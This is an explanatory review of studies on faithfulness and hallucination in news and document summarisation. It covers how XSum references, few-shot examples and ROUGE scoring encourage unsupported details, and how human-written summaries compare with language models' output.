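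The models added unsupported material nearly as often as the references did, as one would expect if they had learned to do so from the references. But they misrepresented the article, an error called intrinsic hallucination, more than twice as often as the references did. The references contain too few such errors to explain this, and Maynez and colleagues warn that the models' own weaknesses also contribute to hallucination. The network that could copy words from the article added the least unsupported material but had the highest rate of intrinsic hallucinations, because a model can copy the right names and still connect them wrongly.

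The models' additions were also much less reliable than the journalists' presumably were. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the pretrained model's hallucinations were false, although the percentages in the table give 89%. The annotators judged each summary as a whole, so a correct "2016" in the same sentence as "Zac Goldwin" counted as false, and the share of individual details that were false must be lower. Even so, the model had learned to add the kind of detail a journalist adds, without having the journalist's knowledge. Pretraining helped somewhat, since this model had the most true additions of the four.

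All four models trained on XSum, so this experiment cannot show what they would have done with better references. Durmus and colleagues provide a comparison by examining models of the same design trained on different datasets. For each combination, annotators judged 200 sentences, which excluded any that the model had copied from the article:

| Model design | Judged faithful, trained on CNN/DailyMail | Judged faithful, trained on XSum |
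|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 70% | 40% |
| BertSum, partly pretrained | 95% | 61% |

Changing the dataset made a difference of 30 to 34 percentage points, and changing the model made a difference of 20 to 25. Contradictions were more common in models trained on CNN/DailyMail, and additions were more common in those trained on XSum. One XSum model wrote that the basketball player Lamar Odom had been "found dead in a helicopter crash in the US state of Nevada", although the article said that his condition was unknown. The sentence has the form of a BBC introduction, including a location for foreign readers.

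Unfaithful references probably don't explain the whole difference. Training on XSum also teaches a model to rephrase almost everything, which creates opportunities for error even when every reference is faithful. In the BertSum sentences, 98% of three-word sequences were new after training on XSum, compared with 39% after training on CNN/DailyMail. The test articles also differed, and XSum's lack their opening sentences. The filtering experiments avoid this problem by changing only the training pairs, and their gains were smaller.

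Models can also add unsupported details without having been trained to summarise on XSum's references. *GenAudit* (2024), which presents a tool for correcting unfaithful text, gives an example from GPT-4. GPT-4 was prompted to use only information from the document, an XSum article about the Scottish Football Association, but it dated the association's statement to 10 November 2016. The article gives no date, and the correct date was 17 November. *GenAudit* attributes the nearly correct date to memorisation.

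### Five examples in a prompt

A large language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This allows a cleaner experiment than training does, because researchers can give the same model the same articles with and without the references.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, did this with several versions of GPT-3, including three that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They used 100 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. One prompt simply asked for a summary, of one sentence for XSum and three for CNN/DailyMail. The other first showed the model five articles with their references from the same dataset. Three crowd workers then judged whether each summary was faithful, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The faithfulness figures below are averages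 of yes-or-no judgements:

| Summaries | XSum, faithful | XSum, coherence | XSum, relevance | CNN/DailyMail, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest instruction-trained model, no examples | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 0.99 |
| Same model, five examples | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 | 0.98 |
| Medium instruction-trained model, no examples | 0.96 | 4.27 | 4.34 | 0.97 |
| Same model, five examples | 0.85 | 4.28 | 3.80 | 0.96 |
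| Small instruction-trained model, no examples | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.87 | 0.88 |
| Same model, five examples | 0.63 | 3.54 | 3.07 | 0.84 |
| Pegasus, trained on each dataset | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 | 0.97 |
| The datasets' own references | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 | 0.84 |

Five XSum references lowered the largest model's faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77, a drop too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 100 articles. Five references from CNN/DailyMail, which the workers judged far more faithful, made almost no difference. The two smaller models showed the same pattern.

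Results from the largest GPT-3 without instruction training also support this. The model followed requests poorly without examples, so it needed them to do the task. With CNN/DailyMail examples, its faithfulness rose from 0.76 to 0.99. With XSum examples, its coherence rose from 2.78 to 4.69, but its faithfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

However, the XSum examples were not typical of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues used only articles of 50 to 150 tokens because the prompt had limited space, and the references for such short articles are probably less faithful than average. They also chose the examples by hand, because a random draw sometimes produced unreadable articles. They used only one set of five, so another set might have had a smaller or larger effect.

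The examples also changed the model's style. Its higher coherence rating suggests that it adopted the BBC's way of writing an introduction, which fits names, titles and places into a single sentence. That style could produce more errors even if all five examples were faithful. The experiment shows that XSum's references make a good model less faithful, but not how much of the drop comes from their unsupported details. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the test with faithful examples in the same style.

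Nobody appears to have repeated the test with XSum references on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024), a comparison of open models, acknowledges that it did not sufficiently explore how the number of examples affects faithfulness. The closest study is *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025), which tested GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and GPT-5 with no examples and with two, on 100 documents from each of eight datasets, none of which was XSum.

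Adding two examples to a plain prompt lowered GPT-4.1's average on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, from 72 to 58. GPT-5's average fell only from 73 to 70. But on SummaC, another automatic measure, both models' scores rose slightly. For one prompting method, the tables for no examples and two examples give identical faithfulness scores on all eight datasets, to two decimal places. At least one table must contain a mistake, so these averages are weak evidence either way. Newer models may well be better at ignoring bad examples, but that remains to be tested.

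### How ROUGE rewards a guess

An invented case, similar to the First Milk pair in XL-Sum, shows how scoring can favour unfaithful summaries. The reference is "Thirty jobs are at risk at two Northdale creameries". The source document supports the number of jobs and sites but names neither the firm nor its trade. Four possible summaries start with "Thirty jobs are at risk at two" and differ only in how they end:

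| Ending | Faithful? | True? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sites" | Yes | Yes | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| "Westmoor creameries" | No | No | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| "Northdale creameries" | No | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Westmoor factories" | No | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The faithful summary has eight words, seven of which match the nine-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 7 ÷ (8 + 9) = 0.82. The summary with the wrong firm matches eight words out of nine and scores 0.89. A model that happens to guess both the firm and the trade correctly gets a perfect score. ROUGE-L gives the same scores here.

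But not every invented detail raises a ROUGE score. The second summary outscores the faithful one only because its guess of "creameries" is correct. If the trade is wrong too, it scores lower than the faithful summary. ROUGE-2 ranks the faithful summary above both false ones, because the wrong name produces two mismatched word pairs.

A short calculation shows when a guess pays. Suppose a summary of s words shares m words with a reference of r words, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2m ÷ (s + r). Adding a word that has a probability p of matching changes the expected score to

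2(m + p) ÷ (s + r + 1)

Adding the word raises the expected F1 if p is greater than m ÷ (s + r), which is half the current F1. The pretrained model in Maynez and colleagues' experiment scored about 38 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. For a summary with that score, adding a name would raise the score on average if the name had more than a 19% chance of being in the reference. If the guess replaces a word that does not match, such as "sites", any chance of a match raises the expected score.

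For example, the pretrained model summarised the mayoral article as "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which scored 66.7 on ROUGE-1. Adding "2016" before "London" would have raised the score to 71.4, while adding a wrong year would have lowered it only to 64.3. A false year lowers the score by the same amount as any other word that is not in the reference, including a correct and useful detail from the article.

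ROUGE can reward unsupported bylines as well as unsupported facts. Tejaswin and colleagues reproduce a Gigaword reference that reads "US takes the credit for Israel-Hezbollah ceasefire by Carole Landry". A model's output, "Us claims credit for lebanon ceasefire", scores 0.47 on ROUGE-1. Adding "by Carole Landry" would raise the score to 0.70, although the source sentence does not mention the reporter.

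How much a name missing from the source affects the score depends partly on the length of the reference. References in CNN/DailyMail are about seven times as long as those in Gigaword, so one or two unsupported details affect a smaller part of the score. Tejaswin and colleagues found that models scored relatively better on pairs with unsupported details in CNN/DailyMail and XSum than in Gigaword.

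### Whether faithful systems score lower

The worked case shows that ROUGE can favour an unfaithful summary, but not how often it does. Zhang and colleagues compared the ranking of their systems by ROUGE-L with the crowd workers' ratings. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree as often as not:

| Rating | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
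|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | −0.27 | 0.54 |
| Coherence | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.72 |

ROUGE-L put about 77% of system pairs in the same order as the faithfulness ratings on CNN/DailyMail, but only about 37% on XSum. The XSum correlation was −0.27, which could easily be chance with 17 systems, so it is safer to conclude that ROUGE-L did not reward faithfulness there than that it reliably punished it. BERTScore and BLEURT, which compare meaning, did little better on XSum, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.08.

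Part of the problem is that models trained on BBC introductions, or shown five of them in a prompt, write sentences that resemble the references in wording and length. They would score well for this style even if ROUGE ignored every name. These models also tend to be less faithful, so the correlation combines a reward for matching the style with a reward for guessing. The correlation became much more positive when Zhang and colleagues used summaries by freelance writers as references.

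#### Choosing summaries by entailment

Maynez and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness by choosing between existing summaries. For each article, an entailment model picked whichever of their four models' summaries the article was most likely to entail. In a second version, they first trained the entailment model on their annotators' judgements, using separate articles to test it:

| Summary chosen | Faithful | Faithful or true | ROUGE-1 |
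|---|---|---|---|
| Always the pretrained model's | 26.9% | 34.7% | 38.4 |
| By entailment | 31.5% | 38.6% | 35.9 |
| By entailment, after training on the judgements | 31.7% | 38.8% | 37.3 |

Anyone using only ROUGE would have rejected both methods, although both produced more faithful summaries. But this is weak evidence that faithfulness itself lowers ROUGE. As Maynez and colleagues point out, three of the four models had much lower ROUGE scores than the pretrained one, so the method lost points whenever it chose one of their summaries. Picking summaries at random would have given an average ROUGE score of 32.9. The second version also recovered more than half of the lost ROUGE without becoming less faithful.

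#### Checking each word during generation

*PrefixNLI* (2025) avoids this problem by changing how a single model writes. A language model normally chooses each word from a list of candidates with different scores. The method adds a small entailment model that reads the article and the summary so far, including the candidate word, and estimates the probability p that the article could still entail the finished sentence. If p is below 0.5, the candidate's score changes by

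λ log(p ÷ (1 − p))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At p = 0.4 the logarithm is about −0.4, and at p = 0.1 it is about −2.2, so a doubtful word loses a little and a clearly unsupported one loses a lot. Words with a p above 0.5 keep their original scores. In the paper's illustration, the language model prefers to call a former goalkeeper "Jeremy", and the penalty leads it to the correct name, "Nicky".

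The paper tests the method on 2,500 articles from each dataset. None of the language models had any special training on the references. Faithfulness here is the percentage of summary sentences that MiniCheck, a separate entailment model, accepts:

| Model | XSum, faithfulness | XSum, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 66.7 → 74.8 | 14.4 → 13.6 | 71.7 → 79.2 | 18.9 → 19.8 |
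| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2 → 82.4 | 14.3 → 14.1 | 80.1 → 85.8 | 18.9 → 19.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 81.5 → 87.0 | 14.9 → 14.5 | 87.9 → 90.8 | 19.0 → 18.9 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 68.3 → 76.1 | 13.1 → 12.9 | 72.2 → 78.7 | 17.2 → 17.3 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 85.2 → 87.5 | 11.4 → 11.3 | 87.9 → 90.3 | 16.3 → 16.5 |

All five models became more faithful on both datasets. ROUGE-L fell for all five on XSum, and rose for four of the five on CNN/DailyMail. *PrefixNLI* attributes the difference to the many unsupported details in XSum's references. The difference is the best evidence that the references themselves cause the conflict, because the models and the method are the same on both datasets. But most of the changes in ROUGE-L are tiny, and several are within the margin of error. The clearest contrast is in the smallest Llama model, which lost 0.8 points on XSum and gained 0.9 on CNN/DailyMail. All the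 faithfulness scores are automatic, although every model also improved on XSum with GPT-4.1 as a second judge.

#### Training for faithfulness

A larger conflict appears in models that learned from the references. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had each of four models write pairs of very similar summaries. Two automatic measures of faithfulness compared the summaries in each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which both measures preferred the same one. They then trained the model to favour the preferred summaries. The method needs source documents but no references. On XSum, it had these effects:

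| Model before this training | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on XSum's references | 61.9 → 86.6 | 36.4 → 33.9 |
| GPT-J, trained on XSum's references | 59.7 → 75.8 | 25.0 → 22.3 |
| Llama 3.2, instructions only | 86.1 → 88.7 | 19.2 → 18.3 |
| Small DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | 82.5 → 83.2 | 14.8 → 14.0 |

Before the extra training, the two models that had learned from XSum's references had the highest ROUGE-L scores and by far the lowest faithfulness. BART would have ranked first on ROUGE-L alone, scoring 17 points above Llama, but it scored 24 points below Llama on AlignScore.

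The training closed BART's gap in faithfulness and lowered its ROUGE-L by only 2.5 points. Most of its lead on ROUGE-L therefore came from something other than the errors the training removed, probably the BBC's style. The trained models also left out some details, which avoided mistakes but may explain part of the drop in ROUGE-L. When GPT-4o mini judged overall quality, it preferred the original summaries from three of the four models. ROUGE-L also fell for all four models on Reddit posts, so the conflict between faithfulness and ROUGE-L is not specific to XSum.

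Yuan and Zhang found a similar conflict in newer models. Across twelve combinations of models and prompting methods, those with higher BERTScores tended to have lower AlignScores, with a correlation of −0.685. This result relies partly on the same suspect faithfulness data, so their human ratings are more useful. Two doctoral students rated summaries of documents from three datasets, written by GPT-5 and by GPT-4.1 with four prompting methods. GPT-5 had the lowest average ROUGE of the five but the highest rating for faithfulness, 4.42 out of 5. Its low ROUGE may not be due to unsupported details in the references, though, because it also had the lowest rating for conciseness, and a long summary loses precision on ROUGE even if all of it is faithful.

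### Where the incentive still acts

Ordinary training does not use ROUGE, so it matters only when researchers use it to make a choice. It has the least influence when they choose between settings or saved versions of one model. Tejaswin and colleagues mention that researchers tune models this way with automatic scores. The candidates have usually learned from the same references, so they are likely to differ only slightly in how much they invent. ROUGE has more influence when researchers compare models or methods, because those comparisons affect what others build on. For example, judged by ROUGE alone, *PrefixNLI* would look like a small step backwards on XSum.

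The incentive is strongest when ROUGE is the reward in reinforcement learning, a use that Ye and colleagues mention, because training then adjusts the model directly towards higher scores. If adding a name with a 20% chance of matching raises the average score, the model can learn to add it. A penalty for leaving the original model's style, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, might not prevent this, especially if the original model already guessed names.

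All three uses matter less than they did in 2020. Ye and colleagues train models on judgements of faithfulness instead of ROUGE, as do Huang, Yan and colleagues, and Google's and Vectara's leaderboards don't use references. Some tests now reverse the old incentive. In the *Thomson* test based on Maynez and colleagues' annotations, a model gets credit for rejecting an unsupported name instead of supplying it.

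ROUGE is still common in research papers. The risk is greatest for teams that train small models on scraped pairs and then choose the version with the highest ROUGE score. On datasets like XSum, a small drop in ROUGE is a poor reason to reject a method that makes summaries more faithful. With *PrefixNLI*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.4 points of ROUGE-L, while the share of its sentences that MiniCheck rejected fell from 18.5% to 13%.

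## Whether paid writers still set a better standard than models

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, most models beat the references in XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Those references are poor summaries, so the result doesn't show how models compare with people paid to summarise the same text. Since 2022, studies that make this comparison have reached different conclusions, depending on the model, the kind of document and what the raters were asked.

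### Short stories in 2022

Wang and colleagues compared SQuALITY's human summaries with the output of two systems built on BART. One read only the opening of each story. The other first searched the story for the sentences most relevant to the question and read those. Freelancers who had written for the dataset rated answers to 100 questions about 20 stories, with three raters for each answer. They knew that some answers came from models, but not which. Ratings ran from 1 to 100:

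| Answer | Correctness | Coverage | Overall quality | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, opening of the story | 34.8 | 15.6 | 18.1 | 40.2 |
| BART, selected sentences | 45.4 | 24.3 | 27.9 | 41.5 |
| Human writer | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 46.6 |

Every rater ranked the human answer above both models' answers on every question. In an answer about a story of conflict between human settlers and the native Jaqs, the better model described the "Terrestrials", who are the humans, as an alien race. Wang and colleagues think vagueness raised even BART's low marks for correctness, because an answer with few details has few that can be wrong.

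The gap between human writers and models was only 5 points in ROUGE-1, but 49 points in the raters' judgments of correctness. The ROUGE-1 comparison was slightly unfair to the human writers, whose answers had three references to match while the models' had four, but that cannot explain such a large difference between the two measures.

ROUGE-1 correlated with overall quality at 0.63 across all 300 answers, but at −0.07 among the 200 model answers and 0.07 among the 100 human answers. The overall correlation is high because the human answers scored higher on both ROUGE-1 and quality. Researchers mostly use ROUGE to compare models with each other, but here it distinguished human answers from BART's without distinguishing good BART answers from bad ones, and BERTScore did no better.

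As a test of models, this experiment is badly out of date, since neither system read the whole story.

### Freelancers and GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues hired six freelancers through Upwork in order to give GPT-3 stronger competition than scraped references. Three of them summarised each of 100 articles, half from CNN/DailyMail and half from XSum, in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. For XSum they received the full article, including the introduction that the dataset removes. A summary took 12 to 15 minutes and earned the writer $4. Crowd workers then rated a sample of 100 in the same way as the models' summaries:

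| Summaries | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Largest instruction-trained GPT-3, no examples | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| The datasets' own references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The 0.64 may be slightly too high, because the separate figures for the two datasets average 0.61. Either way, paying a writer $4 produced a much more faithful reference than scraping did. The model's lead over the freelancers is small and could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

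For a direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues matched the lengths of the freelancers' and the model's summaries. The model overshot any word limit, so they asked it for 25 words to get about 50. Six raters, one of whom had written summaries for the study, compared 100 pairs without knowing the source of each summary. Overall, they preferred the freelancers' summaries and the model's equally often, and they found the freelancers' more informative only 51.1% of the time.

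Although the raters were evenly split overall, some consistently leaned towards the freelancers and others towards the model. Their agreement on which summary was better was therefore only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, barely above chance. The styles were easy to tell apart. Passages that the model copied from the article averaged 12 words, while the freelancers' averaged 2, and the freelancers never copied a whole sentence. The rater who had also been a writer paraphrased heavily in their own summaries, yet chose the model's summary 57% of the time.

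Hiring experts does not stop raters from disagreeing about which summary is better. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), expert raters carefully compared summaries of 50 articles, and their average agreement was 0.044. When two summaries are about equally good, overall preference depends largely on the rater. Overall preference is also a poor test of faithfulness, because raters may care about other qualities too.

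*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) took a stronger position. Its raters preferred language models' summaries to human ones on all five of its tasks, and it found 151 hallucinated sentences in the human summaries and 43 in GPT-4's. The human hallucinations were concentrated in two tasks, which accounted for 108 of the 151. On another task, GPT-4 did slightly worse than people, with 16 hallucinated sentences to their 15.

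The freelancers' summaries also made better references, since ROUGE-L correlated much more strongly with faithfulness on XSum when computed against them than against the BBC's introductions. Part of the improvement may come from style, because the new references no longer favoured models that imitate those introductions, but it still helps someone choosing between models.

### Twelve genres in 2025

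*References Matter* extended the comparison beyond news. Three master's students rated summaries of 48 GUMSum texts, which range over 12 genres. Each text had five human summaries and one from each of four models, in random order and without names. The students scored each summary from 1 to 5 and picked the best and worst of the nine:

| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance | Picked as best | Picked as worst |
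|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.48 | 4.75 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.61 | 4.42 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4.33 | 4.66 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 4.14 | 4.71 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| Human, average of five | 4.48 | 4.54 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

The paper concludes that models typically score higher than people. This holds for coherence, where three of the four models score higher, but not for faithfulness, where GPT-4o scores higher, Claude is level and the two small models score lower. If the students had picked at random, each summary would have been chosen as the best 11% of the time, so the human figure of 9% is only slightly below chance. GUMSum's writers also followed unusually strict rules against adding information, which makes them hard to beat on faithfulness. But each summary was a single sentence, so the test shows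 little about how well people or models write longer ones.

The same paper shows why one good reference is not enough for ranking models. ROUGE usually needs five to ten references, but on SummEval it needs fewer if scores are averaged over all the references instead of taken only from the best match. With averaging and more than three references, ROUGE-L ranked systems more consistently than BERTScore. Most datasets have only one reference, and most papers still use ROUGE, so many published rankings are probably based on too few references.

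BERTScore is not always a safe replacement for ROUGE. *References Matter* ranked the four models on GUMSum using one reference per text, and repeated the ranking with different draws of the reference. The rankings had an average correlation with each other of only 0.17 for BERTScore and about 0.34 for ROUGE-L. BLEURT reached 0.86, but like the other scores it correlated at most weakly with the students' ratings of individual summaries.

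Scoring summaries by their similarity to a human reference can also make human writers look better than they are. In *Not too long do read*, human one-sentence summaries of scientific papers scored higher than models' on ROUGE and BERTScore when the references were other people's summaries of the same papers. The human summaries were closer than the models' to what other people wrote, but that doesn't show they were better.

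### Long and specialised documents

The best recent evidence for human writers comes from documents longer or harder than news articles. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models on five datasets. Three crowd raters read each of 1,820 documents with six unlabelled summaries, one human and five from models, and ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On a scale of 1 to 5, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence.

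Most of these human summaries already existed, and many were the work of specialists, such as the official summaries of EU laws. To test new ones, Liu and colleagues paid 81 crowd workers to summarise 24 documents from each dataset. The workers had up to two hours per document and were not allowed to use AI. The table shows how far each kind of human summary led the models' average on the raters' faithfulness scores for those documents. The last two columns come from a separate, automatic check of the existing summaries, which used only the source document as evidence and gave scores from 0 to 1:

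| Source documents | Lead of existing summaries | Lead of new summaries | Source check, human | Source check, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | +0.34 | +0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scientific papers, for the public | +0.37 | +0.45 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Several news articles on one event | +0.32 | +0.38 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Videos of research talks | +0.29 | +0.32 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| EU laws in 24 languages | +0.38 | +0.44 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

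In every row, the new summaries beat the models' by slightly more than the existing summaries did. This is good evidence that paid writers can still beat strong models, but 24 documents per row are too few to prove that crowd workers can improve on official summaries of EU laws. Some workers may have used AI despite the ban, but that would probably have narrowed their lead by making their summaries more like the models'.

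The advantage of human writers over models seems to grow with the length of the text being summarised. Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into three equal groups by length and compared model judges' scores. The human lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 points for the shortest papers to 0.57 for the longest, and the lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 to 0.54. Length may explain why people and models did about equally well on short news articles in 2023 but not in this study, although the two studies also differ in their models, raters and questions.

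Prompting the models to list a document's main claims before summarising it, or to correct their own first draft, helped a little. People still won about 65% of comparisons on faithfulness, down from 68%.

Liu and colleagues' raters agreed far better than Zhang and colleagues' did, with an alpha of at least 0.70 on every quality. Asking about one quality at a time probably helped, but so did the selection of raters. To qualify, applicants had to score test summaries similarly enough to experts, and only 167 of 787 did. Liu and colleagues also sent reminders when agreement fell, and excluded raters who drifted too far from the others. Their results therefore reflect the views of people who share the experts' standard, and other readers might put more weight on coherence.

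#### When the better summary is less faithful

The scientific papers are the exception in the source check. Their human summaries are news articles for the general public, and journalists often explain a finding with background that the paper leaves out. All five models scored higher than the human summaries when the checker could use only the paper. When it could also search the web, the human score rose to about its level on the other datasets.

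The journalists were less faithful than the models, but not less factual, by the definitions used for summarisation datasets. The raters still gave the journalists higher marks for faithfulness, perhaps because they did not object to accurate background information. A dataset maker who wants references that keep to the source can't rely on good writers alone, and has to tell writers and raters whether background information is allowed.

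#### Medicine

In medicine, the results were closer, even with older models. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* had each specialist answer a clinical question with a short summary of the research. Other specialists compared it with three models' summaries without knowing who wrote which. They preferred the specialist's version in 26 of 50 ratings, about twice the rate expected by chance. But Anthropic's Sonnet nearly matched the specialists on correctness, scoring 9.12 out of 10 against their 9.14, and their leads over it in completeness and usefulness were not statistically significant. The models were also at a disadvantage because they worked from abstracts alone.

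*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital, one by a physician and one by GPT-4o. Two clinicians scored each pair for completeness, correctness and conciseness, again without knowing who had written which summary. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both physicians and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's summaries were more concise but less complete, and these differences cancelled out in the total. They mattered more when the clinicians judged whether they would trust a summary in routine care. Both clinicians trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 85.3%.

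Physicians write summaries under time pressure, so their work is also an imperfect standard. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the text in the model's summaries and 44.8% in those by other physicians. Some of these edits may have been cuts for length, so a higher percentage does not necessarily mean more errors.

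A writer and a model can also share the work. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) preferred human-written research abstracts that a model had edited (45%) to those written entirely by a person or entirely by a model (27% to 28% each). Much of this preference came from participants who knew how each version was produced. For a dataset, the writer could decide what to include and let a model edit the wording, but someone would have to check that the edits had not changed the meaning.

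### Norwegian and smaller languages

*NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a blind test in which the media company Schibsted compared how a journalist, GPT-4 and NorwAI's own model summarised 51 Norwegian news articles. NorwAI's model had the highest average score. The result is preliminary and comes from the model's developers, and the average score does not show whether its summaries were more faithful or just more fluent.

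Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) took more care over the human-written summaries in *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation*. They hired three writers with a background in journalism or media studies, paid them by the hour, and had each summarise the same 63 articles. A second writer then translated every summary between Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian, and so had a chance to notice mistakes.

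Some mistakes remained in the writers' summaries. Touileb and colleagues print an example in which the article reports that Norwegian production of fruit and vegetables is falling, but one summary says that exports fell, and its translation repeats the error. Another summary misspells the agriculture minister's name in both versions. The writers also reported that some articles had too little content and needed outside research, which can easily add unsupported details to a reference.

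Evidence is scarcest for the languages where paid summaries could help most. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) relied on automatic scores because a substantial human evaluation of even some of its languages would have cost thousands of dollars. Its model judge favoured model-written summaries and seemed less reliable in less-resourced languages. Liu and colleagues used native-level speakers for all 24 official EU languages, but covered only 30 documents in each.

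### What a fixed budget buys

A research team with limited money can pay people to write references or to rate models' output. Zhang and colleagues paid $4 for a reference, and Wang and colleagues about $6. For the SQuALITY ratings, Wang and colleagues paid each rater $8 to judge 15 answers, plus another $8 if the rater had not yet read the story. Three people's ratings of one answer therefore cost 3 × $8 ÷ 15 = $1.60, or $3.20 with the reading. A budget of $2,400 would buy one of the following:

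| Purchase | Price | Amount for $2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| One reference per item | $4 to $6 | 400 to 600 items |
| Five references per item | $20 to $30 | 80 to 120 items |
| Three ratings per summary, raters know the text | $1.60 | 1,500 summaries, or two models on 750 items |
| Three ratings per summary, raters must read the text | $3.20 | 750 summaries, or two models on 375 items |

An item is a news article or a question about a story. The prices are only a guide, because they come from different kinds of text. Ratings would also cost more per summary if raters judged only two or three for each text they read.

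For a single comparison between two models, ratings are the better use of money. They are affordable and measure faithfulness directly, whereas ROUGE didn't usefully track quality among SQuALITY's model answers. Suppose one model is faithful 93% of the time and the other 98%, as the freelancers and GPT-3 were, respectively. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs roughly 270 summaries from each model, which would cost about $860 to $1,730 to rate.

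References suit a test set that many teams will use, because they are a one-time cost. Every new model needs new ratings, and because raters differ, a team may also have to pay to have the older models rated again for a fair comparison. Five references per item cost as much as rating between 6 and 19 models on the same items, and a popular test set would soon be used to test more models than that.

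The saving is real only if the references measure something useful. They are best used to show which points people consider important and how well a careful person does the same task, while faithfulness is best checked against the source document. The Norwegian errors suggest that new references need checking too. For about $2,300 at SQuALITY's prices, a team could buy five references for each of 50 questions and have three people check each reference.
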